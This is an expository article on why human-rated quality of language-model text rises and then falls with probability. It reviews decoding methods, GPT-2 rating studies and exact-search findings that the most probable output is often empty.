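# The inverted-U relation between a language model's probability for a text and the quality people see in it

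## How a language model scores a text, and how a text is chosen

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every text it could write. Readers tend to rate more probable texts more highly, but only up to a point. Past that point ratings fall, and the most probable texts are often empty, repetitive or dull. A graph of quality against probability is shaped like an upside-down U.

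Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, give an example from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The prompt is a complaint about a company's phone menu, and it breaks off at "you can still get a live". A nonsensical continuation, full of strings like "llallushoss@rahpx", has a log-probability of −229, and a reasonable one, which grumbles that the company is making excuses, has −86. The most probable of the three, at −23, offers a "link to a phone number here" and then copies out the prompt again. (On this scale zero is certainty, and a more negative number means a less probable text.)

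### From tokens to whole texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the prompt and any text that already follows it, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The chain rule gives the probability of a whole text as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The product includes the probability of a special token that marks the end of the text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against treating this probability as a measure of truth or grammar, because high probability "means typical, not correct".

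Suppose a toy model always answers the question "What happened?" with three tokens, two words and a punctuation mark. The first word is "It" with probability 0.6 or "Nothing" with probability 0.4. The second word is "rained" (0.5), "snowed" (0.3) or "hailed" (0.2) after "It", and "happened" (0.9) or "much" (0.1) after "Nothing". The last token is a full stop (0.8) or an exclamation mark (0.2). Then "It rained." has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, and "Nothing happened." has probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288.

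Products like these become unmanageably small over hundreds of tokens, so researchers add logarithms instead. For "It rained." the natural logarithms are −0.511, −0.693 and −0.223, and their sum, −1.427, is the sequence log-probability. Flipping the sign gives the text's information content, which is higher for more surprising texts. The toy model can write ten different texts. The entropy of its distribution is the average of their information contents, weighted by each text's probability, which is 1.921. The mode is the most probable text, here "Nothing happened.", and its information content is 1.245, well below the average.

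The GPT-2 example is also easier to read as probabilities per token. Raters in that study judged continuations of 30 tokens, so a log-probability of −23 means a typical probability of about 0.46 per token, −86 means about 0.06, and −229 means about 0.0005. In the repetitive text, nearly every token was easy to predict.

The most probable text, called the mode, can still be unlikely. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet it turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Nearly every run contains several tails, and information theorists call the set of such ordinary sequences the typical set. For the same reason, a random draw from a language model almost never produces the mode, so finding it requires a search.

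### Rules for picking a text

A language model supplies probabilities, and a separate rule, the decoding method, uses them to choose a text. Decoding methods differ mainly in how strongly they favor high-probability text.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. On the toy model it picks "It", then "rained", then the full stop, giving a text of probability 0.24. Greedy decoding misses the mode here because three continuations split the 0.6 probability of "It", whereas almost all the probability of "Nothing" goes to "happened". Even so, greedy output is usually very probable.

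Beam search looks a little further ahead by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam width. At each step it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps only the most probable results. With a width of two, the toy search first keeps both "It" and "Nothing". Of the five two-word openings it then keeps "Nothing happened" (0.36) and "It rained" (0.30), and after the punctuation mark it returns "Nothing happened.", the mode. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that beam search finds more probable texts than greedy decoding does but may still miss the most probable one. It is guaranteed to find that text only when the beam is so wide that the search never discards anything. Engineers built beam search for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, where the input largely fixes the output. Aboulalaâ describes it as largely abandoned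 in conversational and creative systems by 2026. Best-of-N is a cruder way to find a probable text, which draws N texts at random and keeps the most probable.

Plain sampling draws each token at random with the probability the model gives it. "Nothing happened." therefore comes up in 28.8% of draws, and the average log-probability of the output is the negative of the entropy, −1.921. The weakness of this method is the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of implausible tokens. Each has a tiny probability, but Aboulalaâ puts their total at perhaps 3% per step. Over 500 tokens, a sampler is practically certain to draw at least one, and the rest of the text has to continue from that mistake.

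The remaining sampling methods are meant to reduce the probability in that tail. Temperature sampling raises every next-token probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which turns the toy model's 0.6 and 0.4 into about 0.69 and 0.31. The average log-probability of its output rises from −1.921 to −1.611. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above one flatten the distribution and so lower the probability of the output. No positive temperature reduces a token's probability to zero.

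Top-k sampling instead keeps only the k most probable tokens and samples from them. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, so the number of tokens it keeps varies from step to step. In the toy model, top-k with k = 2 deletes "hailed", which has a probability of 0.2, and keeps "much", which has only 0.1. Nucleus sampling with a share of 0.9 keeps "hailed", because it takes all three weather words to reach 0.9, and deletes "much", because "happened" reaches 0.9 alone. Aboulalaâ lists nucleus sampling as the default in deployed chat systems, usually combined with a temperature.

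Holtzman and colleagues measured how much each method changes the output's perplexity, using 5,000 passages from GPT-2 per method. Perplexity is the exponential of the average information content per token, so more probable text has lower perplexity.

| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 |
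| Human writers | 12.38 |
| Nucleus sampling, share 0.95 | 13.13 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 |

The model is old and the exact values matter little now, but the ordering follows from how the methods work. Human writing falls somewhere in the middle of that ordering, far from what a search returns.

Every further token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than one, so short texts have an advantage unrelated to their content. Length normalization is meant to remove this advantage by dividing the log-probability by the length, or by the length raised to a power. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual range of that power as 0.6 to 1.0. For example, a text of three tokens with log-probability −3 is more probable than one of ten tokens with log-probability −6. Dividing by length gives the short text −1.0 and the long text −0.6,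 so the long text scores higher. With a power of 0.6, the scores are −1.55 and −1.51, and the long text scores only slightly higher.

A beam search that ranks texts by a normalized score does not search for the most probable text, and it can return a less probable one than sampling would. In *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026), a beam search with built-in length normalization consistently returned less probable answers than sampling at a low temperature. A poor result from beam search is evidence about highly probable text only if one knows how the search scored its candidates.

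### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

The power distribution makes probable texts more probable and improbable ones less so. It raises the probability of each whole text to a power α greater than one, then divides by the sum of these powers over all texts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it "a common misconception" that lowering the token-level temperature to 1/α has the same effect.

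An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that applying a temperature to each token is not equivalent to applying it to whole texts. The first token is either A or B. Two texts begin with A, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and two begin with B, with probability 0.25 each. Squaring the whole-text probabilities gives A a weight of 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 and B a weight of 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. After rescaling, A has probability 0.576 and B has 0.424. A token-level temperature instead acts on the first-step probabilities, which are both 0.5 and remain equal at any temperature.

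| Text | Original | Temperature 0.5 at each token | Whole texts squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, less probable text | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| A, more probable text | 0.40 | 0.471 | 0.542 |
| B, either text | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.212 |

According to Karan and Du, the power distribution weights a token by raising the probability of each possible completion to a power and then adding the results, while temperature adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to that power. Temperature can therefore favour a token with many moderately probable continuations over a token with one highly probable continuation. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling, which temperature does at every token and the power distribution does once, over complete texts. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) expresses the power distribution as low-temperature sampling multiplied by a correction for what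 each token leads to. The two methods agree on the final token because nothing follows it. Top-k and nucleus sampling also rescale at every token, and *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) proves that for some models the resulting distortion grows in proportion to the maximum length of the text.

Zenn and Geiping prove that raising α never lowers the average log-probability of the output, because the rate of increase equals the variance of the log-probability, which cannot be negative. Lowering the temperature, however, can reduce the average. Suppose a first token with probability 0.4 leads to a single text, and another with probability 0.6 leads to a thousand equally probable texts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the second token more likely, and the average log-probability falls from −4.82 to −5.42. Greedy decoding would lower it further, returning a text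 with probability 0.0006 even though one with probability 0.4 was available.

Nobody can compute the sum over all texts in the formula for the power distribution, but it is possible to sample from the distribution without it. Karan and Du start from one text, choose a random position and have the model rewrite everything after it. They then accept or reject the new version based on the ratio of the two texts' probabilities, each raised to the chosen power, corrected for how likely the model is to propose each text from the other. The sum cancels out of this ratio, and after enough rounds the texts approximately follow the power distribution.

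### Reading a curve of quality against probability

An inverted U requires quality to rise over part of the observed range and then fall, which is a stronger claim than that quality levels off. One way to test for this shape is to regress quality on a linear and a squared term, as Sui (2026) does for fiction in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*. The coefficient of the squared term must be negative, and the peak of the fitted curve must lie inside the data. If the peak lies beyond the last observation, the regression shows only diminishing returns.

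Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, say that probability and quality correlate positively up to a threshold and negatively beyond it. The original papers call this peak in quality an "inflection point", but in calculus that term means a point where a curve changes the direction of its bend, so "turning point" is a safer name. Zhang and colleagues, who drew such a curve from crowdworkers' ratings, call the low quality beyond the peak the likelihood trap. Log-probability accumulates token by token, so the turning point for texts of one length is a poor guide to the turning point for texts of another.

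The relation also depends on which texts are compared. A within-prompt comparison uses different answers to the same prompt. It bears most directly on decoding, because a decoding method chooses among answers to a single prompt. An across-prompt comparison pools answers to different prompts, so the difficulty of the prompt can affect both probability and quality. For example, the answer to a question about the capital of France is highly probable and right, while the answer to an obscure question is improbable and often wrong. Probability then correlates with quality across the pool, even if the more probable of two answers to the obscure question is no more likely to be right. Zenn and Geiping measured correctness both ways and found that the relation across prompts often disappears among answers to a single prompt.

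An across-method comparison averages the results for each method, giving one point for beam search, one for nucleus sampling at each setting, and so on. This is useful for choosing a method, but changing the method changes the length and variety of the texts as well as their probability, and any of these could affect the ratings. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) drew such curves for five tasks, including story generation and machine translation, and the trends differed drastically between tasks even though the training objective was the same.

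## People's ratings of texts whose probability is known

The direct way to test for an inverted U is to pick texts from the whole range of probability and ask people to rate their quality. Zhang and colleagues believed in 2020 that they were the first to do so. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at the ends of the range, such as the output of beam search, which does not show where quality begins to drop.

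### The curve from GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Each prompt was the first 20 words of a news article, and the model continued it for exactly 30 tokens. They fixed the length because people find very short samples hard to judge. A fixed length also makes the log-probabilities comparable without normalization.

Zhang and colleagues selected 100 continuations covering a wide range of log-probabilities. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each continuation "Terrible", "Bad", "Passable", "Decent" or "High Quality". The researchers then put texts of similar log-probability into groups of five and plotted each group's average rating. Ratings generally rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and fell beyond it. Over 30 tokens, −58.09 averages −1.94 per token, or a typical token probability of about 0.14.

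The published examples below illustrate the scale. All but one continue a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, that ends with "Quarterback Matt Ryan has the".

| Text | Log-probability | Per token | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after the phone-menu prompt | −229 | −7.63 | 0.0005 |
| Unrelated words, starting "mental Tough O'Rourke Tough apology" | −177 | −5.90 | 0.003 |
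| "team afloat and looks closer to the 2010 Atlanta Falcons", then a sentence on another player | −74 | −2.47 | 0.08 |
| *Turning point of the curve* | −58.09 | −1.94 | 0.14 |
| "team in the thick of the NFC South race", then a copy of the prompt | −14 | −0.47 | 0.63 |

The most probable Falcons text opens with a sentence that a sports reporter would write, and then the model begins to copy the prompt. The repetitive phone-menu text has the same structure. The raters didn't see the descriptions in the table, such as "Repetition", because Zhang and colleagues added them afterwards for illustration.

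The turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9, which is what Holtzman and colleagues measured for top-k sampling with k = 40. If the two sets of passages are comparable, the best-rated continuations were considerably more probable than what people write.

### How well the data locate the turning point

The experiment can't locate the turning point as precisely as the figure −58.09 suggests. Its 100 texts, in groups of five, make 20 plotted points. If those points are spread evenly from −229 to −14, they are about 11 units apart, and only four lie above the turning point. The falling side of the curve would then be based on about 20 short texts.

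The raters also disagreed a lot. Of the 550 crowdworkers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 136 passed a qualification test (the number of raters is given as 146 elsewhere in the paper). The researchers measured agreement on a larger set of ratings, collected to compare decoding methods. When raters judged which of two texts was better, their agreement was about 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averages were more consistent: when the researchers sent the same 150 tasks to one group of workers at midnight and another at noon, both groups showed the same preferences between decoding methods. But those averages come from thousands of paired ratings, and an average over five texts is much noisier.

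A more serious problem is that the two versions of the paper don't make clear whether the curve compares responses to the same prompt. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues describe the rated texts as selected from many prompt-and-response pairs. In a caption in the 2021 workshop version, they write that they generated 100 sentences "for a given context", but in the body they still describe many pairs.

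Whether the 100 texts continue one prompt or several matters because some prompts have much more predictable continuations than others. In the preprint, 99.5% of plain samples for one prompt were less probable than the turning point, while for some other prompts nearly half were more probable. A continuation with a log-probability of −50 could therefore be rare after one prompt and ordinary after another. If the curve pools prompts, its right-hand end contains many texts from predictable prompts, and raters may have disliked something about those texts other than their probability. If all 100 texts continue a single prompt, this problem doesn't arise, but the value −58.09 applies only to that prompt.

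Because every text is 30 tokens long, the model also cannot return an empty or one-word answer. The lower ratings at the high-probability end must therefore come from the content of the texts, and in both published examples the problem is repetition.

### Texts of equal probability

If probability determined quality, texts with the same probability would be equally good on average. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the preprint. They drew samples with three common decoding settings for each of 48 prompts and paired each sample with a plain sample of the same sequence log-probability. Crowdworkers chose the better text in each pair. They clearly preferred samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 to equally probable plain samples. The difference was less clear for the other two settings.

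Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the probability is distributed over the tokens. For example, two texts of 30 tokens can both have a log-probability of −60. In one, every token has a log-probability of −2 (a probability of about 0.14). In the other, 28 tokens have −1.5 (0.22) and two have −9 (about 0.0001). The second text contains two words that hardly fit, and a reader may notice only those. Plain sampling occasionally produces such words, and a temperature of 0.7 makes them much rarer.

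So the curve of quality against probability depends on how the texts were sampled, even for one model and one prompt. The curve for samples at temperature 0.7 would lie above the curve for plain samples wherever the two overlap in probability.

A larger experiment on sentence pairs found much bigger gaps between probability and human judgment. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which one they would be "more likely to encounter in the world". The experiment tested nine language models, from tables of word-pair frequencies to GPT-2.

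To find the models' mistakes, Golan and colleagues had a computer replace words in a natural sentence one at a time. The replacements made the sentence less probable under one model while keeping it at least as probable as the original under another. When people chose between the original and the altered sentence, they consistently preferred the original, even when GPT-2 gave the altered one an equal or higher probability. On these pairs, all nine models predicted people's choices less accurately than chance.

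Some failures are obvious. For example, GPT-2 gives "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a log-probability of −40.45 and "You can reach his stories on an instant" a lower one, −64.92. All ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence.

These results come from a search for sentences that expose the models' errors, so they do not describe typical text. When Golan and colleagues paired natural sentences at random, the models' predictions mostly matched, and even the word-pair table predicted people's choices quite well. Participants also judged how likely they were to encounter a sentence, not how good it was, although Golan and colleagues treat the answers as a measure of acceptability. Still, the experiment confirms at a larger scale that people can find one text far worse than another to which a model assigns equal probability.

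### Sampling up to the turning point

If ratings rise with probability up to the turning point, a decoding method that favours probable texts but excludes those past that point should do well. Zhang and colleagues built such a method, called selective sampling. It draws a complete text by plain sampling and discards it if its log-probability is above a cutoff, which they set at the turning point. Otherwise it keeps the text with a chance that grows with the text's probability. The kept texts follow a power distribution with everything above the cutoff removed.

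With a power of two, the method very strongly favors probable texts, keeping about 40% of the samples it draws at −59 and 0.7% of those at −63. At −74, the level of the sensible Falcons continuation, it keeps about one in eight million. Nearly all of its output therefore has close to the highest probability the cutoff allows, which is where the curve predicts the best ratings.

The ratings were poor. In a comparison with over 38,000 paired ratings of almost 10,000 texts, Zhang and colleagues found that selective sampling consistently did worse than all the other methods, among which nucleus sampling came out best when quality mattered most. (They also write that plain sampling had the lowest quality of all, so the statement about selective sampling presumably holds between settings with similar diversity.)

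One of the two reasons they offer is the effect they had found in pairs of equal probability. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling all favour texts in which each token is probable, and people seem to like such texts. Selective sampling uses only a text's total probability, so it accepts a text with two absurd words as readily as an equally probable text with none.

The other reason is that a single cutoff does not suit every prompt. For some prompts, nearly half of the plain samples have a log-probability above −58.09. Selective sampling discards them all, and the authors suppose that it keeps the worse half. If they are right, ratings for those prompts were still rising at −58.09 and peaked at a higher log-probability. The authors suggest a cutoff that adapts to the prompt, but they did not try one.

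The failure of selective sampling shows that the peak's location, measured on one set of texts, did not work as a general rule for choosing texts, but it does not refute the inverted U. In the workshop version, Zhang and colleagues kept the curve but left out the value −58.09, the test with equal probabilities, and selective sampling.

### Two more rating studies with GPT-2

Also in 2020, a second group, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, set the probability of the text in advance. Their paper, *Mirostat*, describes a sampler that aims for a chosen information content per token. After each token, the sampler compares that token's information content with the target, then widens or narrows the set of tokens it will sample from next. The paper measures information in bits (base-2 logarithms). One bit equals 0.693 of the natural-logarithm units used above.

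Basu and colleagues asked 43 people at two universities to rate nine texts of about 300 words each. All nine continued the same passage, about the mathematician Claude Shannon meeting Alan Turing. A person wrote one, and GPT-2 wrote the other eight, two each at 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 bits per token. One text in each pair came from the new sampler and the other from nucleus sampling. Participants scored each text's fluency, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7.

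Texts at 3 bits per token scored best on all three measures, and more than half of the raters thought a human had written them. Three bits is 2.08 natural units, close to the turning point of 1.94 per token that Zhang and colleagues found.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the neighbouring levels were 2.5 and 4 bits, and a peak anywhere in a wide range between them could have produced the same result. The falling side of the curve consists of two texts at one level. Basu and colleagues had also found that GPT-2 stops repeating whole sentences at about 2.5 bits, so the experiment ended just where the repetitive texts begin. But all the texts continue the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot explain the result.

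Nucleus sampling and the new sampler received similar ratings at each level. Both methods cut off improbable tokens at every step, so neither produces many texts with a few absurd words in otherwise predictable prose. The comparison was therefore unlikely to reveal a difference in quality between such texts and others of equal probability, and it doesn't contradict the finding that this difference can exist.

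A human continuation of the Shannon passage measured an average of 5.3 bits per token under GPT-2, about the same as the 5.4 bits of the model's own plain samples. At 5 bits per token, GPT-2 wrote incoherent text, including a claim that Shannon broke "the great El-Fran jujito with a German accent". Human text can be improbable under the model and still make sense, because the writer can draw on knowledge of the subject that the model lacks. A turning point measured on a model's own output therefore applies to that output, and human writing of the same probability can be much better.

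Meister and colleagues plotted the curve again in 2022 with many more texts, while testing the idea that good text has an information content close to the model's entropy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on short stories that people had written from prompts, and used BART, another language model, to summarize news articles. The decoding methods ranged from greedy decoding and beam search to nucleus and plain sampling. For each method and task, five annotators rated 200 texts on a scale from 0 to 7. They scored stories for fluency and naturalness, and summaries for quality and accuracy.

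Meister and colleagues published the plot of ratings against information content for the stories only. Because the stories differ in length, they divided each one's information content by its length. They then grouped the stories into intervals of this value and plotted the median score for each interval. The scores again rose and then fell.

People's ratings give good support for the falling side of the curve, where quality drops as probability rises. Meister and colleagues found that the text raters placed last for each prompt often had much lower information content than the model's average, which means it was unusually probable. This was still true after dividing by length, so short texts alone do not explain it.

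The study provides much less evidence about the rising side. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were more than one standard deviation less probable than the model's average output, because most of the decoding methods avoid improbable text. For that end of the range, Meister and colleagues rely on the common observation that very improbable text is usually incoherent. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose texts from the improbable end, so the two studies together cover the range better than either does alone.

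The plot also mixes the effects of probability and decoding method, because the most probable stories come mainly from greedy decoding and beam search, and the less probable ones from sampling. Matched pairs like those Zhang and colleagues used could have separated the two effects, but Meister and colleagues did not include any.

### Ratings and surprise since 2025

GPT-2 is now a very old and weak model. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full experiment, in which people rate texts across the full range of probability, with a current model. Several studies from those years have tested parts of the relation or something close to it.

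Psychologists proposed a similar curve long before language models existed. *Between Predictability and Randomness* (2025) describes Daniel Berlyne's work on the "Wundt" effect, people's tendency to like things of medium complexity best. Researchers have reported the effect for music and product design. One explanation is that people can learn nothing from a pattern that is either fully predictable or random. The paper hypothesizes that short generated lines of text between these extremes will be most useful to writers looking for inspiration. It also cites strong evidence that tastes differ widely between people.

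Sui ran the closest modern test, using 28 open models, including versions of OLMo, Qwen and Gemma. Each model continued published short stories by one sentence, using plain sampling. Sui calculated the information content of the model's sentence and of the author's original sentence. Another language model, trained on experts' preferences between pieces of creative writing, scored the quality of the resulting passages.

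More surprising sentences tended to score slightly higher. The average rank correlation was 0.07 for human-written sentences and 0.11 for model-written ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A significant inverted U, with its peak within the range of the data, appeared in 34% of the combinations of model and story collection for human sentences and in 31% for model sentences. The peaks were at sentences much more surprising than average, 1.98 standard deviations above the mean for human sentences and 1.48 for model sentences. On average, a curve explained less than one percentage point more of the variation in quality than a straight line did.

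Even this modest curve depends on the choice of scale. When Sui reran the regressions with perplexity in place of information content per token, the share of combinations with an inverted U fell from 34% to zero for human sentences but stayed at 31% for model sentences. Both measures put the texts in exactly the same order, so a real peak on one scale would also be a peak on the other. But a squared term is a crude test for a peak, and stretching one end of the axis can change the result.

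Two features of the design probably weakened the relation. The scoring model rated passages of 150 to 400 words, but the information content was measured only for the last sentence. All the generated sentences also came from plain sampling, so the set contains few of the extremely probable texts that a search would return. Sui's results fit the falling side of the older curves, where quality tends to drop as probability rises, but the quality scores came from a machine, not from people.

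In *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the 2020 term "likelihood trap" to newer models, Qwen3 and Llama 3, when their text is either repetitive or full of safe, generic words. For about 100,000 tokens of encyclopedia text, they recorded each token's rank among Qwen3-8B's possible next tokens. Standard sampling methods mostly chose the first- or second-ranked token, while people more often chose tokens ranked third to twelfth, or lower. This is good evidence that a newer model's output is more predictable than human writing. But the ranks only show what people write, and readers might still prefer the more predictable text.

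Research on metaphor suggests caution in using surprise as a measure of creativity. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports moderate correlations between a word's information content and people's ratings of how novel a metaphor is. It also describes a 2021 experiment in which the language model BERT tended to give novel metaphors lower probabilities but did not clearly separate them from nonsense. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) compared information content with word frequency, using eight sizes of the Pythia model at 154 stages of training. Word frequency predicted novelty ratings better throughout. A text can be improbable simply because it contains rare words, so studies relating probability to creativity need to control for word frequency.

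Readers' ratings of surprise are no better as a guide to which stories are good. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), readers rated real stories well above generated ones for coherence, enjoyability and fairness to the reader, but their ratings of surprise did not clearly differ between the two groups. The paper suggests that readers feel surprise both when a writer skilfully misleads them and when a story is incoherent. Surprise had a weak negative correlation with fairness (−0.13), while coherence had a strong positive one (0.65).

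## Exact search for the most probable text

The raters in the GPT-2 experiments judged highly probable texts, but not the most probable text of all, the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the mode for a machine translation system using exact search, which, unlike beam search, is guaranteed to find it. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

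### How the search can be exact

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model can write more 20-token texts than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can score them all. Exact search avoids most of this work because adding tokens to a partial text can't make it more probable. Once a partial text is less probable than a complete text the search has already found, none of its continuations can be the most probable text, and the search can skip them all.

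Stahlberg and Byrne first run an ordinary beam search and use the score of its result as the first score to beat. Their program then runs a depth-first search, extending one partial text as far as it can before going back to the last point with untried tokens and continuing from there. Any complete text with a better score sets the new score to beat. At every step the program tries the end-of-text token first, because finding a complete text with a good score early lets it skip more of the remaining texts.

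Greedy decoding on the toy model from the first section returned "It rained.", with probability 0.24. Exact search can use that score as its starting bound and drop "It snowed" (0.18) and "It hailed" (0.12) before reaching the punctuation mark. Under "Nothing", it drops "Nothing much" (0.04) but continues with "Nothing happened" (0.36) and finds the mode, "Nothing happened.", at 0.288. It rules out six of the ten possible texts without completing them.

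This search can work on real models because the probabilities of all partial texts of a given length add up to at most one. If the best complete text so far has probability p, at most 1/p partial texts of that length can be more probable than it. With p at one in 10,000, the search has at most 10,000 partial texts to extend at each length. The search is therefore fast when the most probable text has a high probability, but it can become impractically slow when that probability is very low.

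### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English news sentences into German with the base Transformer, a standard model at the time. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. The probability of an empty translation is the probability that the end-of-text token comes first. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human reference translation. Beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3, and greedy decoding scored 29.3. BLEU penalizes output that is too short, so the 2.1 mainly reflects missing text.

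Beam search did well because it failed to find the mode in 57.7% of cases. It never produced an empty translation, so it failed every time the mode was empty, and those cases make up about nine in ten of its failures. It loses the empty translation at the first step of the search. If ten possible first words are each more probable than the end-of-text token, a beam of width 10 permanently drops the empty translation, even if every translation it keeps ends up less probable.

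Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give an example from Chinese-English translation in which the source is a headline about business groups appealing to China over a cybersecurity law. The empty translation has a probability of about one in 2,700 (log-probability −7.89). "Corporate groups complain to China about cyber security laws" has a probability of about one in 20,000 (log-probability −9.91). The empty text is therefore more than seven times as probable as the good translation.

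Widening the beam helps beam search find the most probable translation more often, but it makes the translations worse. Stahlberg and Byrne found that beam search with a width of 100 still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences, and that BLEU fell because the translations became too short. They concluded that machine translation "requires just the right amount of beam search errors", which they considered highly unsatisfactory.

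Three other systems had the same problem:

| Translation model | Mode is empty | Beam search (width 10) misses the mode | BLEU of beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, big | 25.8% | 32.1% | 31.7 |
| SliceNet (a convolutional network) | 41.2% | 46.0% | 28.8 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 47.7% | 58.4% | 28.6 |
| Transformer, base | 51.8% | 57.7% | 30.3 |

The model that translated best had the fewest empty modes, but the second best had the most, so better translations don't guarantee a better mode. The models are also harder to compare because the base Transformer came from a different training run than the other three, which were part of a competition entry.

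Length mattered more than architecture. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, almost every mode was empty. Banning the empty translation didn't solve the problem either. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source, many of the new winners were between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length, still much too short. (A later section takes up the causes of this bias.)

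With the length fixed exactly, however, the most probable translations were as good as beam search's or slightly better. They scored 37.0 on BLEU, the same as beam search, when they had to be as long as the beam search output, and 37.9 when they had to be as long as the human reference.

Length normalization needs a modified search because an added token can raise the normalized score. Stahlberg and Byrne therefore searched for the best translation at each length and compared them. The selected translations were about the right length and scored 36.4, compared with 27.2 for exact search without normalization, but slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search.

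These last figures come from only 48.3% of the test sentences, because the researchers gave up on any sentence that took more than a day. The remaining sentences were evidently easier, since unmodified exact search scored 27.2 on them and 2.1 on the full set. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the most probable translation of the right length is also good for long sentences.

### Larger models and other bad modes

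Yoshida and colleagues applied the same search to newer models, the largest of which was LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023. The main obstacle was memory, because a Transformer stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, and a search hundreds of tokens deep would need a copy of them at every branching point. They stored only the newest token's results at each point and rebuilt the rest if the search returned there to try another continuation. This saved enough memory to run LLaMA-7B on a single graphics processor.

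The most probable output was empty for 57.7% of the Chinese sentences given to a translation model, and for 28.7% of the 1,571 short stories that a version of GPT-2 had to finish with one sentence. LLaMA-7B then received 1,000 written instructions, as did Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it with further training on instructions and answers.

| Model | Mode is empty | Typical probability of an empty answer |
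|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

An empty answer is less surprising from LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, than from Alpaca or Guanaco, whose training examples always contained a full answer. Those two models still assigned some probability to an empty answer. For 7.7% of the instructions, Guanaco's probability for an empty answer was tiny but still higher than its probability for any other answer.

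Longer inputs again produced more empty modes, even though the translation model gave the empty output less probability as its input grew. Yoshida and colleagues explain that longer inputs have more good translations to share the probability, so the probability of each one falls faster than that of the empty output. They argue that a few bad examples in the training data could produce empty modes even in a perfectly trained model. The story model is an exception, because its training stories were much cleaner than translation data. They attribute its empty modes to the model itself, which probably retained behavior from GPT-2's original training.

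The three LLaMA models also had bad modes that contained text. Alpaca's mode was the placeholder "nooutput", in angle brackets, for 46 of the 1,000 instructions. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt. LLaMA-7B's modes often repeated the prompt, and some were fragments of math typesetting code. GPT-2's most probable texts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also copied the prompt.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a longer account of the same experiments, reports that the non-empty modes of the instruction-trained models were usually of high quality, and that open-ended inputs were more likely to have empty modes. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer.

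For short translations, the mode can be good or incomplete. For one Chinese sentence, the mode is "Now I'm your family.", a good translation with a log-probability of −2.52, or about 8%. For another, which means that the year should be 2014 and not 2013, the mode is "Rather than 2013." (−5.04), which isn't empty but leaves out the correct year. The full translation, "It should be 2014 instead of 2013.", is less probable (−5.70).

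### Tasks with few right answers

If open-ended inputs cause bad modes, tasks with only a few acceptable outputs should have good ones. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, tested this by training the same Transformer architecture to translate and to correct grammar. A sentence usually has many good translations but only a few good corrections. The researchers confirmed this by measuring how much human reference answers to the same input differed.

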